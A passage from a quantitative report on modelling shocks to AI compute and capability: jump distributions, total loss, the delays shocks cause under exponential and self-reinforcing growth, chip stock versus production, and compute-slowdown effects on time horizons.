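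### Total loss

Under both the lognormal and the exponential, the surviving fraction Y is never exactly zero. Merton's conditions allow a total loss, and a forecaster can include one by setting Y = 0 with probability π for each shock and otherwise drawing Y from one of the other distributions.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average log jump is minus infinity if the probability π of a total loss is above zero, even one in a billion. A small π has little effect on average compute, however. If 2% of the shocks in the one-sided exponential model become total losses, the average surviving fraction falls from 0.591 to 0.579, and the growth of average compute falls by about 0.001 a year.

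Replacing zero with a tiny fraction keeps the average log jump finite, but the average then depends on the fraction chosen. With π at 2%, a floor of one thousandth lowers it by about 0.12 and a floor of one millionth by about 0.26, though both mean that practically nothing is left.

A better way is to report both the chance of avoiding a total loss and the average log growth on the paths that avoid one. Total losses arrive at the rate λπ, so the chance of avoiding one for t years is e^(−λπt). With λ at 0.1 and π at 2%, that is 98% over ten years and 90% over fifty. The average log growth on the paths without a total loss is 1.386 − 0.098 × 0.693 = 1.318.

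Total loss is also permanent in this equation, because zero multiplied by any growth factor is still zero. The installed stock of AI chips would not stay at zero if factories survived to make new ones. The chips are also spread across many countries, so an event that destroyed all of them would probably destroy much else. Total loss makes more sense for the compute of one company, which can go bankrupt, or for the largest training runs, which a permanent worldwide ban could end without destroying any chips.

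### Whether upward jumps belong in the same process

Kou's distribution mixes gains and losses in one stream of shocks, which is mathematically the same as running two independent streams. For example, if losses arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year and gains at 0.04, the combined stream has a rate of 0.14 a year, and 29% of its shocks are gains. The equivalence fails if the two rates change at different times or if gains and losses affect different quantities, and both are likely for AI.

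The most detailed recent model of upward jumps in AI comes from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Wachter and Wachter assume that the AI sector's productivity occasionally jumps by a fixed factor, which they infer from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These five firms spent $155 billion in 2022, and the paper puts their spending for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion.

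The inference assumes that the firms expect at least to break even. In the model, the capital that a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, spending of $155 billion was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion before the boom. A boom by a factor F requires firms to replace the first year's wear, expand the stock F-fold, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Setting this total equal to $2,452 billion gives

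F = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

or a log jump of 0.99.

The estimate of 2.69 is fragile, and is best read as the size of the boom that would justify the spending. Spending for 2026 and 2027 makes up three quarters of the total. Most of the 2026 figure comes from management forecasts, and Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure themselves because no firm had given formal guidance. The same calculation for each firm alone gives factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Wachter and Wachter also concede that the spending may be a bubble, in which case managers believe in a productivity gain that has not happened. Rivals who each hope to win the whole market may also build more than the market can use.

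Later booms in the model have the same size. Their probability is 50% a year for 2029 and 2030, chosen to represent the greatest uncertainty, and 4% a year afterwards, inferred from stock prices. For the whole economy, the model adds disasters as a separate term, with a probability of 3.6% a year and a log size of −0.15. The disaster probability stays constant while the boom probability rises and falls, so a single arrival rate with a fixed p could not describe both.

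Assuming a fixed boom size also affects the results more than it appears to. If boom sizes were exponential, as in Kou's upward half, with the same average log jump of 0.99, η₁ would be 1.01 and the average boom would multiply productivity by about 100. With Oracle's log jump of 1.81 as the average, η₁ would be 0.55 and the average multiplier would be infinite. Booms of this size are so close to Kou's limit of η₁ > 1 that a forecaster who lets their size vary has to cap it or stop reporting averages.

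A more basic reason to leave out upward jumps for the installed stock of chips is that the stock can't grow suddenly. Bombing can destroy a chip in a second, but making one takes months, and building a data centre takes longer. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a boom leaves existing capital intact and makes firms want more of it, so investment surges for years. In the compute equation, this surge is a period of higher drift b. A forecaster who measured b during the surge has already included the boom, so adding a jump would count it twice.

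AI capability might jump upward more easily, since a new algorithm can spread as fast as a file. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, listed modelling such discontinuous progress as an open problem and suggested adapting Monte Carlo simulation to it. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as compute, data and research effort grow gradually.

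Their main argument concerns fields where many people work hard on the same measure and research splits into many smaller problems. If progress needs all of them solved, solving one exposes the next bottleneck. If each contributes separately, the total is a sum of many partly unrelated advances, and such sums vary less than their parts. They also find only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct on a task in one step. The two they describe in detail each came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute.

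But a jump-diffusion models change over calendar time, and Shah and colleagues make no claim about that. They think AI systems that automate research could speed up progress drastically, but they would still call this continuous because research effort would also have risen. Their argument also gives no reason to expect drops to be gradual, since a war that destroys half the chips would suddenly change the inputs. They also make an exception for a shift to an entirely new paradigm, which could bring new problems and a different rate of progress.

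The historical evidence behind their view comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports a search of 37 technological trends. The search found ten events that each clearly contributed more than a century of progress at the previous rate at once. For example, explosives had gone from about half to twice the power of TNT per unit of mass over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Another five events clearly contributed between ten and a hundred years of progress, and 48 more departed from trends that were too unclear to judge.

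These counts are a poor guide to how common jumps are among technologies in general, because AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* chose case studies that it describes as potentially discontinuous. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of these held up under closer study, as its author assumes, 8% of technologies would have a large and clear discontinuity, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. Both figures are shares over the whole recorded history of each technology or trend, so converting them into an arrival rate, in events per year, requires knowing how many years each record covers.

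Measuring jumps in years of progress causes a bigger problem, because ten years of progress is a small factor in a slow trend and an enormous one in a fast trend. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest liners, and it counts as a jump of more than a century because ships had been improving slowly. In the invented example, compute quadruples every year, so the same fourfold jump would be worth one year of progress and would not appear in AI Impacts' tally. A ten-year discontinuity in that example would be a jump by a factor of about a million.

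The size of a jump also depends on the trend a researcher measures it against. Grace finds that the *Great Eastern*, a giant ship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that was itself accelerating. The record is therefore evidence that enormous leaps are uncommon, but it provides almost no information about jumps of two- to tenfold, the sizes a capability forecaster would most want to include.

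### A rule for choosing

What the forecaster knows about the shock should decide the distribution.

A fixed fraction is enough when the shock is a specific event whose damage can be calculated, such as the destruction of all data centres in one region. A model with several such events needs a list of fractions, each with its own arrival rate.

When the forecaster knows only that the shock is a loss and roughly how large it is on average, the one-sided exponential should be the default. It needs only one parameter, rules out gains and gives extreme losses a meaningful probability. If the definition of a shock includes a minimum size, the exponential should start at that minimum. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, use economic and financial data to estimate both the arrival rate and the size distribution of shocks to the capital stock. A forecaster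 with comparable data on compute should also estimate η from the data.

The lognormal distribution suits shocks whose losses cluster around a known typical size, where the standard deviation of the log losses is at most about a third of their average. With a wider spread, too many of the shocks drawn from the distribution are gains instead of losses.

Kou's full distribution, which covers both upward and downward jumps, is appropriate only when both affect the same quantity at constant rates. That could be true of a company's share price but is unlikely for the world's stock of chips. Otherwise, the model should represent upward jumps as a separate process or as a change in the drift. If total loss is possible, it should have its own probability, and the forecast should give the chance of avoiding it separately from the growth rate.

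When a question depends on losses above 90% from a single shock, none of these distributions is safe to use alone. The forecaster should calculate the answer with both the exponential and the lognormal and publish both results, because the gap between 3.6% and 1.0% comes entirely from the choice of distribution.

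## How shocks interact with exponential and faster growth

A shock that destroys half the world's AI chips delays when compute reaches higher levels. Forecasters mostly care about this delay, because they forecast dates. The length of the delay depends on how fast compute was growing, and on whether growth speeds up or slows down as the level of compute rises.

### The delay from one shock

Compute here still means the installed stock of AI chips. A shock that leaves a fraction Y of the stock lowers its logarithm by |J| = −ln Y. The logarithm then rises again at b a year, so the stock returns to its old level after

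delay = |J| / b

After the shock, the stock follows the same path it would have followed without it, but with a constant delay. In the invented example, a halving causes a delay of 0.693/1.386 years, or six months. A stock that would have reached 256 times its starting level after four years gets there after four and a half. A millionfold increase takes about ten and a half years instead of ten.

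A halving always costs one doubling time, so the same shock costs more time when growth is slower.

| Yearly growth | Lose half | Lose 90% | Lose 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.6× | 9 months | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.4× | 2.1 years | 6.8 years | 13.7 years |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's latest figure for the growth of compute capacity. Brownian noise makes the delay vary between runs but doesn't change its average.

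The delay stays at six months only if growth resumes at the old rate. If the stock grew 5× a year after the shock instead of 4×, it would be back on its old path in 3.1 years. If it grew only 3× a year, the delay would keep lengthening. A level that was five years away before the shock would then be 6.9 years away, a delay of almost two years. A shock that damages chip production as well as the stock could slow growth in this way.

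### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

The delay and the gap in compute are different quantities, and only under exponential growth do both stay constant.

The Gompertz equation, a standard model of tumour growth, describes growth that slows as it approaches a ceiling. The logarithm of the population rises at a rate proportional to its distance from the logarithm of the ceiling. *Gompertzian population growth under some deterministic and stochastic jump schedules* (2016) shows that a sudden proportional loss adds a fixed amount to this distance, and that the addition then decays exponentially. If the distance halves every year, a population that loses half its members is at 50% of the size it would have had without the loss just after it happens, 71% a year later and 84% after two years.

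The population still follows its old path with a constant delay, however, but the delay makes less difference to its size as the path flattens. If an electricity shortage were already slowing the growth of the chip stock, a shock might leave almost no visible trace after a few years.

When growth accelerates, the delay is again constant, but the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed paths keeps widening. For a single country or company that is hit by a shock while its rivals are not, this gap may matter more than the delay.

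### The rate at which shocks cancel growth

In the example, a shock costs half a year and comes once every ten years on average, so compute loses 5% of its time to shocks. This agrees with the earlier result that average log growth falls by 5%, from 1.386 to 1.317. Growth stops when shocks cost a full year every year:

break-even arrival rate = b / E[|J|]

Halvings cancel growth when the interval between them equals the doubling time. In the example, that takes 1.386/0.693 = 2 halvings a year. At 40% yearly growth, one halving every 2.1 years would be enough.

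The ordinary average of compute over many runs grows faster than compute in a typical run, so its break-even rate is higher, at 2.8 halvings a year.

Wars and crises could not plausibly halve the world's stock of chips twice a year. The break-even rate matters more when growth is slow. A stock that grew by 5% a year between shocks would make no long-run progress if shocks halved it every 14 years.

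### Populations hit by random catastrophes

Population biologists reached the same break-even condition when studying how long a species survives. In a 1978 model by Floyd Hanson and Henry Tuckwell, each disaster removes a fixed number of individuals, according to *Persistence times of populations subject to random disasters* (1980). In *Logistic growth with random density independent disasters* (1981), Hanson and Tuckwell made the losses proportional to the population, as in the compute equation. They found that the two models give very different survival times, especially for small populations near extinction.

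Proportional losses never bring a population to exactly zero, so a model of extinction needs a threshold above zero. *Semi-parametric inference for the absorption features of a growth-fragmentation model* (2014) gives the example of a population that grows exponentially, suffers random disasters, and dies out once it falls below a threshold. A forecaster could set a similar threshold for compute, such as the smallest stock that can still support frontier training.

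Hanson and Tuckwell's 1981 model was hard to solve because growth slowed gradually near the ceiling. Lande's *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (1993) lets the population grow at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling, and solves the model exactly. Below the ceiling, long-run growth in Lande's model is b − λ|J|, the same as average log growth in the compute equation. Survival times depend on whether this rate is positive.

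In the example, when halvings come at 0.1 a year, each doubling of the ceiling multiplies the average time to extinction by about 91. At one halving a year, still below break-even, it multiplies that time by 3.5. At three a year, above break-even, each doubling adds only one year. These figures come from Lande's approximations for large populations. A large reserve therefore protects well only against shocks that are rarer than the break-even rate.

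Lande used the result to show that neither catastrophes nor ordinary environmental variation is always the greater risk. Several ecologists had concluded that catastrophes are more dangerous, because survival time seemed to rise only with the logarithm of population size. Lande traced that pattern to a model that assumed negative long-run growth. With positive long-run growth, a population of modest size can survive catastrophes for a long time.

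Schlomann (2017), in *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth*, ranked rare catastrophes against Brownian noise by holding the average population constant. Schlomann took Hanson and Tuckwell's model and replaced its rare, large catastrophes with ever smaller and more frequent ones, which become Brownian noise in the limit, adjusting the growth rate and the ceiling to keep the average the same. The average time to extinction rose by orders of magnitude, so the rare catastrophes were much more dangerous than the noise. For compute, two models with the same average can therefore give very different chances of falling below a floor.

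Schlomann also derived the average population under catastrophes, ignoring extinction:

average population = ceiling × (1 − λ|J| / b)

When a population has stopped growing on average, it gains as much log size between catastrophes as it loses in them, and the formula follows from this balance. In the example, the average population is 95% of the ceiling at 0.1 halvings a year, 50% at one, and zero at two, which is the break-even rate.

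### Growth that feeds on itself

All these models assume that log growth stays constant or slows. AI research might instead speed up its own progress, because better AI systems do more research. Let A be the quality of AI software, called capability from here on, and suppose

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε)

where c and ε are positive constants. The log growth rate is c × A^ε, so it rises with capability. Here *The Singularity Has a Distribution* uses ε = 0.39, from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. That value is the difference between two estimates, 1.40 for the returns to research labour and 1.01 for how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

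The equation is easiest to solve for A^(−ε), which falls at the constant speed ε × c. It reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, after

R = A^(−ε) / (ε × c)

A shock that leaves a fraction Y of A multiplies A^(−ε) by Y^(−ε), so it multiplies the remaining time R by the same factor. A halving multiplies R by 2^0.39 = 1.31. If software quality initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, R starts at 16.65 months, and a halving at that point adds 5.2 months. A halving when 3 months remain adds 0.9 months.

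A halving sets exponential growth back by the same amount of time whenever it happens. Under self-reinforcing growth, the delay is always 1.15 times the current doubling time, which keeps shrinking. A late shock therefore delays the explosion less than an early one, though it opens a wider gap with any rival that escaped it. If a halving happens 16.65 months before the explosion was due, the undisturbed path is twice as high as the shocked one just after the shock, seven times as high a year later and 38 times as high after 15 months.

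Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, and takes the infinity as a sign that the equation must fail before that point. The delay caused by a drop doesn't depend on the infinity, because once capability has regained its old level, it reaches every higher level late by the same amount, as long as the equation still holds there.

Whether the shock lowers A at all matters more. An order to delete the best models might lower A directly, whereas a war that destroyed chips would mainly slow the research that raises A.

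Ord gives a general formula for the time that growth takes between two levels, and applying it to the range a shock destroys gives the delay for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A):

delay = the integral of dx / f(x) from Y × A to A

One of Ord's examples is dA/dt = A × ln A, which grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. A halving at A = 16 delays growth by 0.29 time units, and one at A = 1,024 delays it by 0.11. The delay shrinks as capability rises, but there is no explosion date to measure it against.

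The same example shows one way shocks can do lasting damage. Ord's condition for unlimited growth requires f to be positive at every level above the starting point. That is enough if capability only rises, but a shock can push it below the starting point. If A = 1.8, halving it gives A = 0.9, where A × ln A is negative and capability keeps shrinking without further shocks. A modeller who adds shocks therefore has to check the sign of f at lower levels too.

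### A random date for the explosion

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao, Yang and Sha) replaces the smooth path of capability, A, with ideas that arrive at random times, each multiplying A by 1 + h. The average wait for the next idea is proportional to A^(−ε), so the waits shrink as capability rises. If each idea doubles capability and ε is 0.39, each wait is on average 76% as long as the one before. The average waits are then 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, which add up to 19 months. Infinitely many ideas therefore arrive in a finite time, and Li and colleagues call the end of that time the explosion.

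In the model, the explosion is provably certain if ε is above zero and impossible otherwise. This holds for any distribution of idea sizes, as long as the sizes are positive, independent and drawn from the same distribution. Randomness therefore affects only the date of the explosion.

The date of the explosion is more uncertain when each idea is larger. If each idea improves capability by 1%, the explosion comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of runs. If each doubles it, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, and if each multiplies it by ten, 6.9 to 57 months. The range widens because larger ideas mean fewer, longer random waits, which don't average out the way many short ones do. Li and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts, partly because nobody can measure the size of an "idea".

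The uncertainty also stays proportional to the time left. If the parameters are known, a forecaster 2 months from the expected explosion has the same percentage uncertainty as one 20 months away. Unknown parameters add to the uncertainty. Li and colleagues use a published estimate, which gives a wide range for the strength of the feedback, to calculate a 74% chance that ε is positive. Even if ε is positive, the smooth equation gives a 7% probability that the explosion is more than ten years away, and the expected wait is infinite because ε might be barely above zero.

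Even without shocks, an explosion is not certain. Li and colleagues prove that capability never becomes infinite if each idea takes a fixed time, however short, to deploy before it speeds up research. With a three-month lag, the logarithm of capability would eventually double about every 6.4 months, which is still extremely fast. They also show that moving a growing share of AI labour out of capability research can turn the explosion into exponential growth. At their central values, that share would have to reach 47% when capability is ten times today's level and 85% when it is a thousand times.

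Li and colleagues say they have not shown that their results are robust to negative shocks. Their scaling result applies at any level of capability, so a single shock is easy to add, but repeated shocks need a separate argument. Halving capability at the start multiplies every possible time to explosion by 1.31. If each idea doubles capability, the average time rises from 19.0 to 24.9 months, and the 90% range becomes 12.7 to 41.8 months.

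### Repeated shocks and paths that never recover

The following derivation is this report's own. It keeps the smooth equation and adds shocks that arrive at a constant rate λ. Each shock multiplies capability by a fraction Y.

It helps to follow the remaining time R instead of A. R falls by one month each month, and every shock multiplies it by m = Y^(−ε), which is 1.31 for a halving. Suppose R starts at R₀ and the first shock comes after a time t₁. R is then m × (R₀ − t₁). If a second shock follows after a further time t₂, R becomes m² × (R₀ − t₁ − t₂/m). After n shocks,

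R = m^n × (R₀ − t₁ − t₂/m − t₃/m² − … − t_n/m^(n−1))

The explosion happens if the bracket ever reaches zero, that is, if

t₁ + t₂/m + t₃/m² + … > R₀

Each later interval counts for less, so the infinite sum on the left is finite. For halvings, the sum averages 4.2 times the mean interval between shocks. Sometimes the early intervals are so short that the sum never reaches R₀. The bracket then stays positive forever, the factor m^n grows without limit, and capability falls towards zero. So for every λ above zero, the explosion is no longer certain.

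The sum on the left has the same form as the explosion date in the model of ideas, where each wait is also shorter than the last by a constant factor. If every shock is a halving, the sum has exactly the distribution that Li and colleagues derived for doubling-sized ideas. If shock sizes instead follow the one-sided exponential distribution, the sum follows a gamma distribution, by another of their results. Either distribution can be used to calculate the probability that the explosion never comes. The table assumes 16.65 months left at the start and an average log loss of 0.693.

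| Shocks per year | Every shock a halving | Shock sizes vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than one in a trillion | about one in a million |
| 1 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 3 | 55% | 46% |
| 4 | 82% | 70% |

At the example's rate of 0.1 shocks a year, it hardly matters that explosion is no longer certain. About 87% of paths explode before any shock arrives, and nearly all the others still explode, but later than they would have without shocks.

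The reason is that self-reinforcing growth has a break-even level of capability instead of a single break-even rate. Log growth slows as capability falls, while shocks keep coming at the same rate. Growth and losses balance where the doubling time equals the average interval between halvings, which is ten years in the example. To lengthen the doubling time from 4.5 months to ten years, shocks would have to reduce capability to about 1/4,500 of its starting level, which takes twelve halvings in quick succession. When shock sizes vary, a few very large shocks can have the same effect, which is why the chance in that column is so much higher.

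The outcome is still uncertain if the model replaces smooth growth with ideas that arrive at random. Each shock lengthens the average wait for the next idea but not for the next shock, so the chance that no further idea ever arrives is above zero.

Research on populations has reached a similar conclusion. Marguet and Smadi (2019), in *Long time behaviour of continuous-state nonlinear branching processes with catastrophes*, modelled parasites in a line of dividing cells. Each division is a catastrophe for the parasites because it splits them between two daughter cells. Marguet and Smadi conclude that these catastrophes can prevent the parasite population from exploding, and that cells might protect themselves by dividing more often.

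Shocks might also become more frequent as capability rises, for instance if governments fought over advanced AI. *On population growth with catastrophes* (Goncalves, Huillet and Löcherbach, 2020) derives the probability that a population growing in this self-reinforcing way becomes infinite before its first catastrophe. The formula implies that if the arrival rate of shocks rises at least as fast as A^ε, as the growth rate of log A does, a shock is certain to come before the explosion, however close the explosion is.

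### How a separate source of growth restores recovery

A path fails to recover in the derivation because all growth comes from capability itself. If human researchers would go on improving AI software even with very weak AI systems, the equation needs another term:

dA/dt = a × A + c × A^(1+ε)

Here a is the log growth that humans provide on their own, so log growth never drops below a, however far capability falls. If a exceeds λ|J|, growth is greater than the average loss from shocks at every level of capability, and capability returns to its starting point after any loss. To meet this condition in the example, humans would have to improve software by just over 7% a year.

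Recovery also makes the explosion certain again. Each time the path returns to its starting level, it has at least an 87% chance of exploding before the next shock, so the chance that it never explodes is zero. Marguet and Smadi prove that, under some further conditions, explosion is also certain in their populations if growth outpaces average losses when the population is small.

Human research may help even more than the extra term suggests. The growth theory behind the self-reinforcing equation assumes that ideas get harder to find as A rises, so they should get easier to find when A falls. With the estimate of 1.01, halving A would about double the log growth that a fixed number of human researchers achieve. Any steady amount of human research would then be enough for A to recover eventually, although A might stay low for a very long time if shocks were frequent. This assumes that the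 researchers can go back to work after the shock, which would be true after most financial crises but not under a permanent ban on AI research.

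## What a shock hits: installed chips, chip production or capability

In Merton's equation, a shock changes a level at once, and the loss is permanent unless a later gain makes up for it. That suits a share price, which has no tendency to climb back after bad news. Compute can recover because factories keep making chips, so a company that loses a data centre to a fire can order replacements. If a war destroys the chip factories, data centres keep the chips they have but run short later. A forecaster modelling "a shock that halves compute" therefore has to specify whether it halves installed chips or chip production.

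### The installed stock and the factories behind it

The following derivation is this report's own. Let C be the installed stock of AI chips, measured by their processing capacity, and let P be the capacity that factories add per year. Chips wear out or become too costly to run at a rate d, so

dC/dt = P − d × C

GATE's equation for physical compute has the same form. Here production grows at a rate of b a year, shocks can hit C and P separately, and there is no random noise. With d at 0.2, a stock that received no new chips would shrink by 18% in a year.

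Without shocks, the stock also grows at b, and production equals (b + d) × C. In the invented example, production is 1.586 times the current stock per year. This rate can exceed the current stock because the stock quadruples within the year.

Now suppose a shock leaves a fraction u of the chips and a fraction v of production, and production then resumes its growth at b. Let q be the stock as a share of what it would have been without the shock. Substituting into the equation gives

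dq/dt = (b + d) × (v − q)

q(t) = v + (u − v) × e^(−(b+d)t)

So q starts at u and approaches v, covering half the remaining distance every ln 2/(b + d) years. In the example, that is 0.437 years, or 5.2 months.

If a shock destroys half the chips and leaves production alone, u is 0.5 and v is 1. The stock drops to 50% of its trend, climbs to 75% after 5.2 months and 90% after a year, and continues to approach the trend. The number of missing chips falls slowly, as the destroyed chips reach the age at which they would have worn out anyway, but the trend quadruples every year, so the missing chips soon become a small fraction of it. A stock level expected a year after the shock arrives 25 days late, and one expected two years after it arrives five days late.

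If production halves and the chips survive, u is 1 and v is 0.5. The stock doesn't jump and keeps growing, at first at a log rate of 0.59 a year instead of 1.386. Relative to its trend, it falls to 75% after 5.2 months and approaches 50% in the long run. By the delay formula of the previous section, half the trend level means a lasting delay of six months. Merton's jump produces the same delay, but here it builds up over about two years.

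Merton's jump is the special case in which u equals v. For example, if a shock destroys half the installed chips and half of chip production at the same moment, the stock falls to 50% of its trend and stays there.

In every case the lasting loss, and therefore long-run growth, depends only on v. If the example's shocks destroyed chips without reducing production, average log growth would stay at 1.386, or 4× a year, instead of falling to 3.73×. The stock would be about 3% below its trend on average, because it would usually recover long before the next shock.

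Wear has little effect on these results while growth is fast. Without wear, the gap would halve every 6 months instead of every 5.2 months. The growth rate matters more, since the gap would take 15 months to halve if production grew 1.4× a year.

Epoch AI's figures for the real stock lead to similar conclusions. By the arithmetic at the start of this report, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would grow to about 53 million by the end of 2026. If a disaster had destroyed half the chips on the first day of 2026 without affecting production, the stock would end the year at 43 million, 19% below trend. If it had instead halved production for the year and left the installed chips intact, the stock would reach about 37 million, 31% below trend.

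The first case assumes that chip production continues, but this could fail because companies buy chips partly with the money that earlier chips earn, as in GATE. If purchases fall in proportion to the installed stock, v falls with u and the loss becomes permanent. But a shortage also raises the price of computing, which makes new chips more profitable. A regional disaster probably leaves v close to 1, since buyers elsewhere still have money and a reason to spend it, but a worldwide disaster might not.

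### Production stops and slower growth

A blockade might stop chip production completely. If production stopped for six months and wear shrank the installed stock by 10% in that time, the stock would end at 45% of its trend level, because it would otherwise have doubled.

If chip makers kept building factories during the blockade, production can return to the level it would have reached by then, and the gap between the chip stock and its trend closes in the usual way. If construction stopped too, production restarts where it left off. The stock then settles at half its trend, a permanent delay of six months, which equals the length of the stop.

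A lasting fall in the growth rate does more damage than any of these shocks, but it is the hardest to notice at first. If production growth drops from 4× to 2× a year, the stock is still at 90% of its old trend after six months. After five years, the stock has grown 57-fold instead of 1,024-fold and is more than two years behind, and the delay lengthens by six months every year. If growth returns to 4× after two years at 2×, production remains one year behind its old trend.

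| Shock in the example | Stock as a share of trend at once | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the chips destroyed | 50% | 77% | 90% | 98% | None |
| Production halved | 100% | 73% | 60% | 52% | 6 months |
| Both halved (Merton's jump) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6 months |
| Six-month stop, then back on schedule | 100% | 45% | 75% | 95% | None |
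| Six-month stop, then growth from the old level | 100% | 45% | 48% | 50% | 6 months |
| Production growth cut to 2× for good | 100% | 90% | 73% | 41% | Grows without limit |

To use these results in a jump-diffusion, a forecaster can apply Merton's equation to chip production and calculate the installed stock from it, with a separate parameter for the fraction of installed chips that survives a shock. To model a change in growth, the forecaster has to include a jump in b, because no single jump in the level has the same effect.

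### A simulated invasion of Taiwan

One amateur simulation applies the shock to chip production. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) models two fictional companies from *AI 2027*, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, with invasion dates of March and November 2026. OpenBrain has about nine times DeepCent's compute in May 2025. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4× a year and DeepCent's grows 5×, so without an invasion DeepCent would catch up in January 2031.

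The post assumes that an invasion cuts American companies off from Taiwanese chips and reduces their supply by a factor of 12 to 18. At the invasion date, the code divides OpenBrain's monthly additions by 18 and leaves its installed chips intact. OpenBrain's compute also rises 2.5-fold then, because the government gives it its American rivals' chips. After that, monthly additions grow again at the old rate.

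In the notation above, the supply cut is a shock with u = 1 and v = 1/18, and d = 0 because the code does not include wear. OpenBrain's monthly additions fall from 10.7% of its stock to 0.6%. Compared with a merged company that kept its supply, the lasting delay is ln 18/ln 3.375, or 2.4 years. The delay from a 12-fold cut would be 2.0 years. With the November 2026 date, DeepCent overtakes OpenBrain about 13 months after the invasion instead of in 2031.

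Wear would make this worse. If chips wore out at a rate of 0.2 a year, production at an eighteenth of its old level could not replace those that fail, and OpenBrain's stock would at first shrink by about 12% a year. But other assumptions exaggerate the damage. According to the post, both countries would have to rely on domestic chips, yet the code slows only OpenBrain, while DeepCent keeps growing 5× a year. American production also never catches up in the code, though a government that had lost its chip supply would presumably build factories as fast as it could.

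In the post, whether a loss of chips erases OpenBrain's lead also depends on how research speed responds to compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, OpenBrain keeps its lead unless China steals one of its models. If research speed is proportional to compute, both companies have done the same amount of work by October 2028 after a November 2026 invasion.

### Why capability usually slows and does not fall

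A trained model is a file, and copies of it survive the loss of the chips that trained it. If we define frontier capability as the capability of the best existing model, it can fall only if every copy of that model disappears. Losing compute makes the next models weaker than they would have been, or delays them, so a war that destroyed half the world's chips would appear as a flat stretch on a chart of frontier capability.

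Accessible capability, the capability of the best model a given person can use, has no such protection. Running a model for customers takes chips, so a shortage could force companies to ration their best models. A government order can also restrict access even when the supply of chips is unchanged, as happened in June 2026.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

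For the public, accessible capability suddenly fell and then suddenly recovered. The frontier did not fall, because the model still existed. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 before the public regained Fable 5, so the length of the drop also depended on the user. The recovery was not quite complete, because Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter. According to Anthropic, the filter flags harmless coding requests more often than before and passes the requests it blocks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

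Such an order can also slow progress at the frontier. Fortune (2026) noted that the ban would have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees too, and people who cannot use the best model may do slower research. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A model of AI inputs would miss both events because neither destroyed any compute. A forecast of what the public can use would need a separate shock for them, with its own rate and recovery time.

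### Time horizons when compute growth slows

How much frontier progress slows depends on the link between compute and capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that link using METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with 50% reliability. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

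In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. After an adjustment period, which they put at months when compute grows fast, the growth of algorithms is proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, then

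growth of horizon = θ × (1 + φ) × growth of research compute

where θ is the response of the horizon to training compute and φ is the growth of algorithms for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Both the horizon and compute have grown at constant rates, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that θ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

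They tested whether θ is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. If θ is constant, the horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after correcting for models that had not used their compute efficiently. The line flattens somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

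The forecast uses a reconstruction of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, based on tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, it uses OpenAI's own spending projection to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

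The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI passes the easier ones before the slowdown begins. The same pattern appears in the stock model when production growth falls permanently. The dates depend on the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025, so the four-year gap between them is more informative than either date alone.

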